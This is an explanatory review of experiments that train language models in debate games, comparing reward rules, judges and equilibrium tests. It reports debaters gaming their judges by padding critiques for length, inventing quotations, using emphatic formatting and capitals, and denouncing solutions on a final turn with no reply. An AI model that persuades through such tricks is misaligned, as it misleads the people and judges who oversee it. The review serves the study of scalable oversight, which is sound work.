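These results depended on the word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the experiment that accuracy collapsed during training.

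The rewards in those runs were still *r* and 1 − *r*. With no length penalty, the game was closer to constant-sum than the version that worked. The minimax theorem still applied, but the game's value to Alice was close to 0 on almost every problem. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, all her strategies get a reward of 0, so all of them are optimal, including the ones that give wrong answers. The rewards then don't train Alice to prefer right answers.

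Another of the team's experiments had opposed rewards but no arguments. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem, and the one it preferred earned 1 while the other earned 0. Kenton and colleagues classify this as single-player training, but it is formally a symmetric constant-sum game between two copies of Alice, neither of which could point out the other's mistakes. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than in ordinary single-player training, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

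Word limits didn't remove every exploit. At 150 words, Bob used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to answer in under 50 words. Bob mostly bluffed against this judge, inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the problem.

When Alice could reply to Bob, accuracy with the weaker judge rose nearly to that of the shorter debate with the stronger judge. But her rebuttals came to rely on capital letters and accusations.

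Exploits of this kind may carry over easily to new problems, and one that works on every problem can remove the honest margin on all of them. In runs with only a fifth of the training problems, Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did.

### When a misleading critic does little harm

Alice can improve even when the critic exploits the judge. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems with a similar debate. Alice's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to attack solutions in harsh language whether or not they were correct, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and denounce it in the second, when Alice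 could no longer reply.

This is possible because Alice learns from differences in reward between her solutions. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, Bob wins most debates, but Alice's average reward is still 0.15 higher when she is right. In the Google DeepMind runs without a word limit, Bob won so consistently that this difference could only have been small.

The rise in accuracy is not strong evidence for debate, because some of the gain may have come from the model learning to work within a 768-token limit on its reasoning. The researchers set this limit to leave room for improvement, since the starting model could already solve most of the problems.

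Kenton and colleagues don't require Bob to be honest either. Users see only Alice's first answer, and the team compares Bob to a lawyer who argues his side as strongly as possible. For this purpose, Alice only has to earn more for a correct solution than for a wrong one when Bob gives his best reply, even if the correct side doesn't win most debates.

### Does the critic need to learn?

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tested an exactly zero-sum debate without training any models. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model then estimated the probability that each solution was correct, given each critique. The critic is rewarded for a low estimate and the proposer for a high one, and nothing else affects their rewards.

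The group imitated training with *best-of-n* selection, in which a player draws *n* options at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best. From a pool of 50, a player ends up with the option ranked *k* from the bottom with probability

(*k*/50)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*k* − 1)/50)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *n* = 10, the top option comes up 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The calculation first selects critiques, then selects solutions by how well they hold up against those critiques.

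On ten competitive programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on these questions and on grid puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

Accuracy was almost the same whether the critic used a random critique or the best of ten. Arcadia Alignment considers this inconclusive because its sample was too small to detect a modest benefit. Kenton and colleagues had less success with a critic that didn't learn. In their preliminary runs, debate with such a critic did no better than training Alice alone, and they concluded that Bob has to learn alongside her.

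Both results could be right. A long training run can teach a model a trick that fools the same critic on every question, but best-of-*n* selection can't, because it treats each question separately.

On the programming questions where a better critic helped, it often did so by finding a concrete counterexample. On one question where even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, selecting among them lowered accuracy.

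One debate concerned a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the critic tested several small cases and found that the formula seemed to match, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic tested a star with two arms of length one, for which the formula gives 6, and said the right answer was 4. The judge's score then fell to zero.

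The critic is right that the formula is wrong, but miscalculates the answer. The first step reaches one end of the network, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average, so the right answer is 5. Selection favours whatever lowers the judge's score, and here a false calculation led to the correct verdict.

### Noise, KL penalties and separate objectives

In an earlier experiment, from their 2023 work on large games, Chen and colleagues deliberately added noise to the rewards. They had two GPT-3.5 debaters, which they did not train, argue about 100 reading questions. After each round, the debaters saw the judge's probabilities for the two answers, with separate random noise (standard deviation 0.2) added for each debater.

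If the judge gives Alice's answer a probability of *q*, Alice sees a reward of *q* + *n*<sub>A</sub> and Bob sees 1 − *q* − *n*<sub>B</sub>, where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are random noise. The total, 1 + *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>, has a standard deviation of about 0.28, but it averages 1 whatever the debaters say, so the noise doesn't change the equilibria. Chen and colleagues added the noise because randomness helps some learning methods in very large games. It gave a statistically significant improvement only when the debaters also chose their words with some randomness, and even then only barely (p = 0.045).

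*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained one version of Llama 3 8B to argue both assigned sides in debates about short stories. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the probability the judge gave its side, so the two rewards added up to one.

The KL penalty built into the training method has a nominal weight of 0.5. This overstates its strength, because the method multiplies the judge's probability by 7 before comparing speeches. If training fitted its target perfectly, the debater would choose a speech with probability proportional to

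(reference model's probability) × exp(7*r*/0.5) = (reference model's probability) × exp(14*r*).

On the scale from −1 to 1, this corresponds to a weight of 1/7, or about 0.14. If one speech wins 60% of the time and the alternative wins 50%, the odds of giving the first rather than the second would be multiplied by about four. The penalties may not separate exactly, because each debater reads the other's opening speech before giving its own second speech.

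After the debaters were trained, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate. Refutation probably contributed little, because the judge was equally accurate on single-round debates, in which neither side could reply. The trained debaters did quote 96% more words from the stories. Models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent quoted less than before, and the judge became no more accurate.

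Some experiments move much further from zero-sum rewards. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate. They trained Bob to minimise the squared error of his probability estimates, using a stronger model's verdicts as the truth. Alice's reward encouraged her to expose his errors and to reach correct final answers. Both can do well when Alice defends a correct answer and Bob's estimates are accurate, so their rewards don't add up to a constant, unlike in the theory.

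Guan and Hou updated Bob five times as often as Alice, in line with the theory. The debaters still settled on strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a fundamental mismatch between equilibrium incentives and what this kind of training can learn. But they used models as small as one billion parameters and rewards that weren't zero-sum, so the experiment can't rule out other explanations.

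Comparison runs without training show why format penalties are useful. Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability in these runs, and the failures appeared in the results as zero error. If training had used that score, Bob would have gained by breaking the format.

| Experiment | Reward rule | Judge | Shared weights? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Judge's probabilities plus separate noise; total averages 1 | GPT-3.5 | Same model, no training | More correct verdicts with noise and random sampling |
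| *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Judge's probabilities, which add up to 1, and a KL penalty | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Yes | Judge 4 points more accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues | *r* and 1 − *r*, with length and format penalties | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yes | Accuracy peaked higher and lasted; critic dominated without word limits |
| Wells and colleagues | Opposed rewards from the judge's verdict | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Yes | Solver improved, but the critic misled the judge |
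| Arcadia Alignment | One score, exactly zero-sum | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B | Same model, no training | Critic helped on some tasks; optimising it added little |
| Guan and Hou | Separate objectives, not constant-sum | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | Degenerate strategies |

### Measurements that would test the theory

The debaters' total reward is easiest to measure. Under Google DeepMind's rules, it should approach 1 as the debaters learn to avoid penalties. If it stayed well below 1 or depended on which Alice was paired with which Bob, the extra terms might be affecting the equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues track each player's reward, including penalties, but neither they nor the other teams report how the total changes over training. A constant total would not be evidence of honesty, because the total would also have been close to 1 in the runs where Bob won nearly everything.

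Cross-play, in which debaters meet opponents they didn't train with, would test interchangeability. Kenton and colleagues did this within a single run, pairing each Alice with Bobs from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. Win rates between a model and its current opponent can't show whether either is improving, because they stay level when both improve equally fast.

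Nobody has reported cross-play, in which a debater from one training run faces an opponent from another. If neither debater in either run could gain more than ε by changing strategy, giving Alice the other run's Bob should change her expected reward by at most 3ε. A bigger change would show that at least one run was further than ε from equilibrium, but a smaller one wouldn't prove that both were close. The runs would need the same rules and judge, so Kenton and colleagues' existing debate runs, which used word limits of 50, 100 and 150, aren't ideal.

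A stricter test is to freeze Alice and train a new Bob solely to beat her. If he outscores the original Bob, the original could have gained at least the difference. Tests like this exposed DORA's weaknesses in two-player Diplomacy, but none of the debate experiments reports one. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob against a frozen Alice, they rewarded him for correct verdicts rather than for beating her.

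These tests concern equilibrium, so developers also need to measure the honest side's advantage. On problems with known answers, they could compare Alice's rewards for correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, each against a Bob trained to beat that kind of solution. The judge's correlation with the truth is the closest published measure, but it averages over problems.

Developers can check part of this before training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs. In those, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated the critic's objections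 without checking them.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The critic in this study could also agree with the solution, in which case both debaters won or lost together. If developers used those outcomes as training rewards, both debaters would gain whenever they agreed on a wrong answer and the judge accepted it. Developers could keep the test of the critic and the judge but train with opposed rewards.
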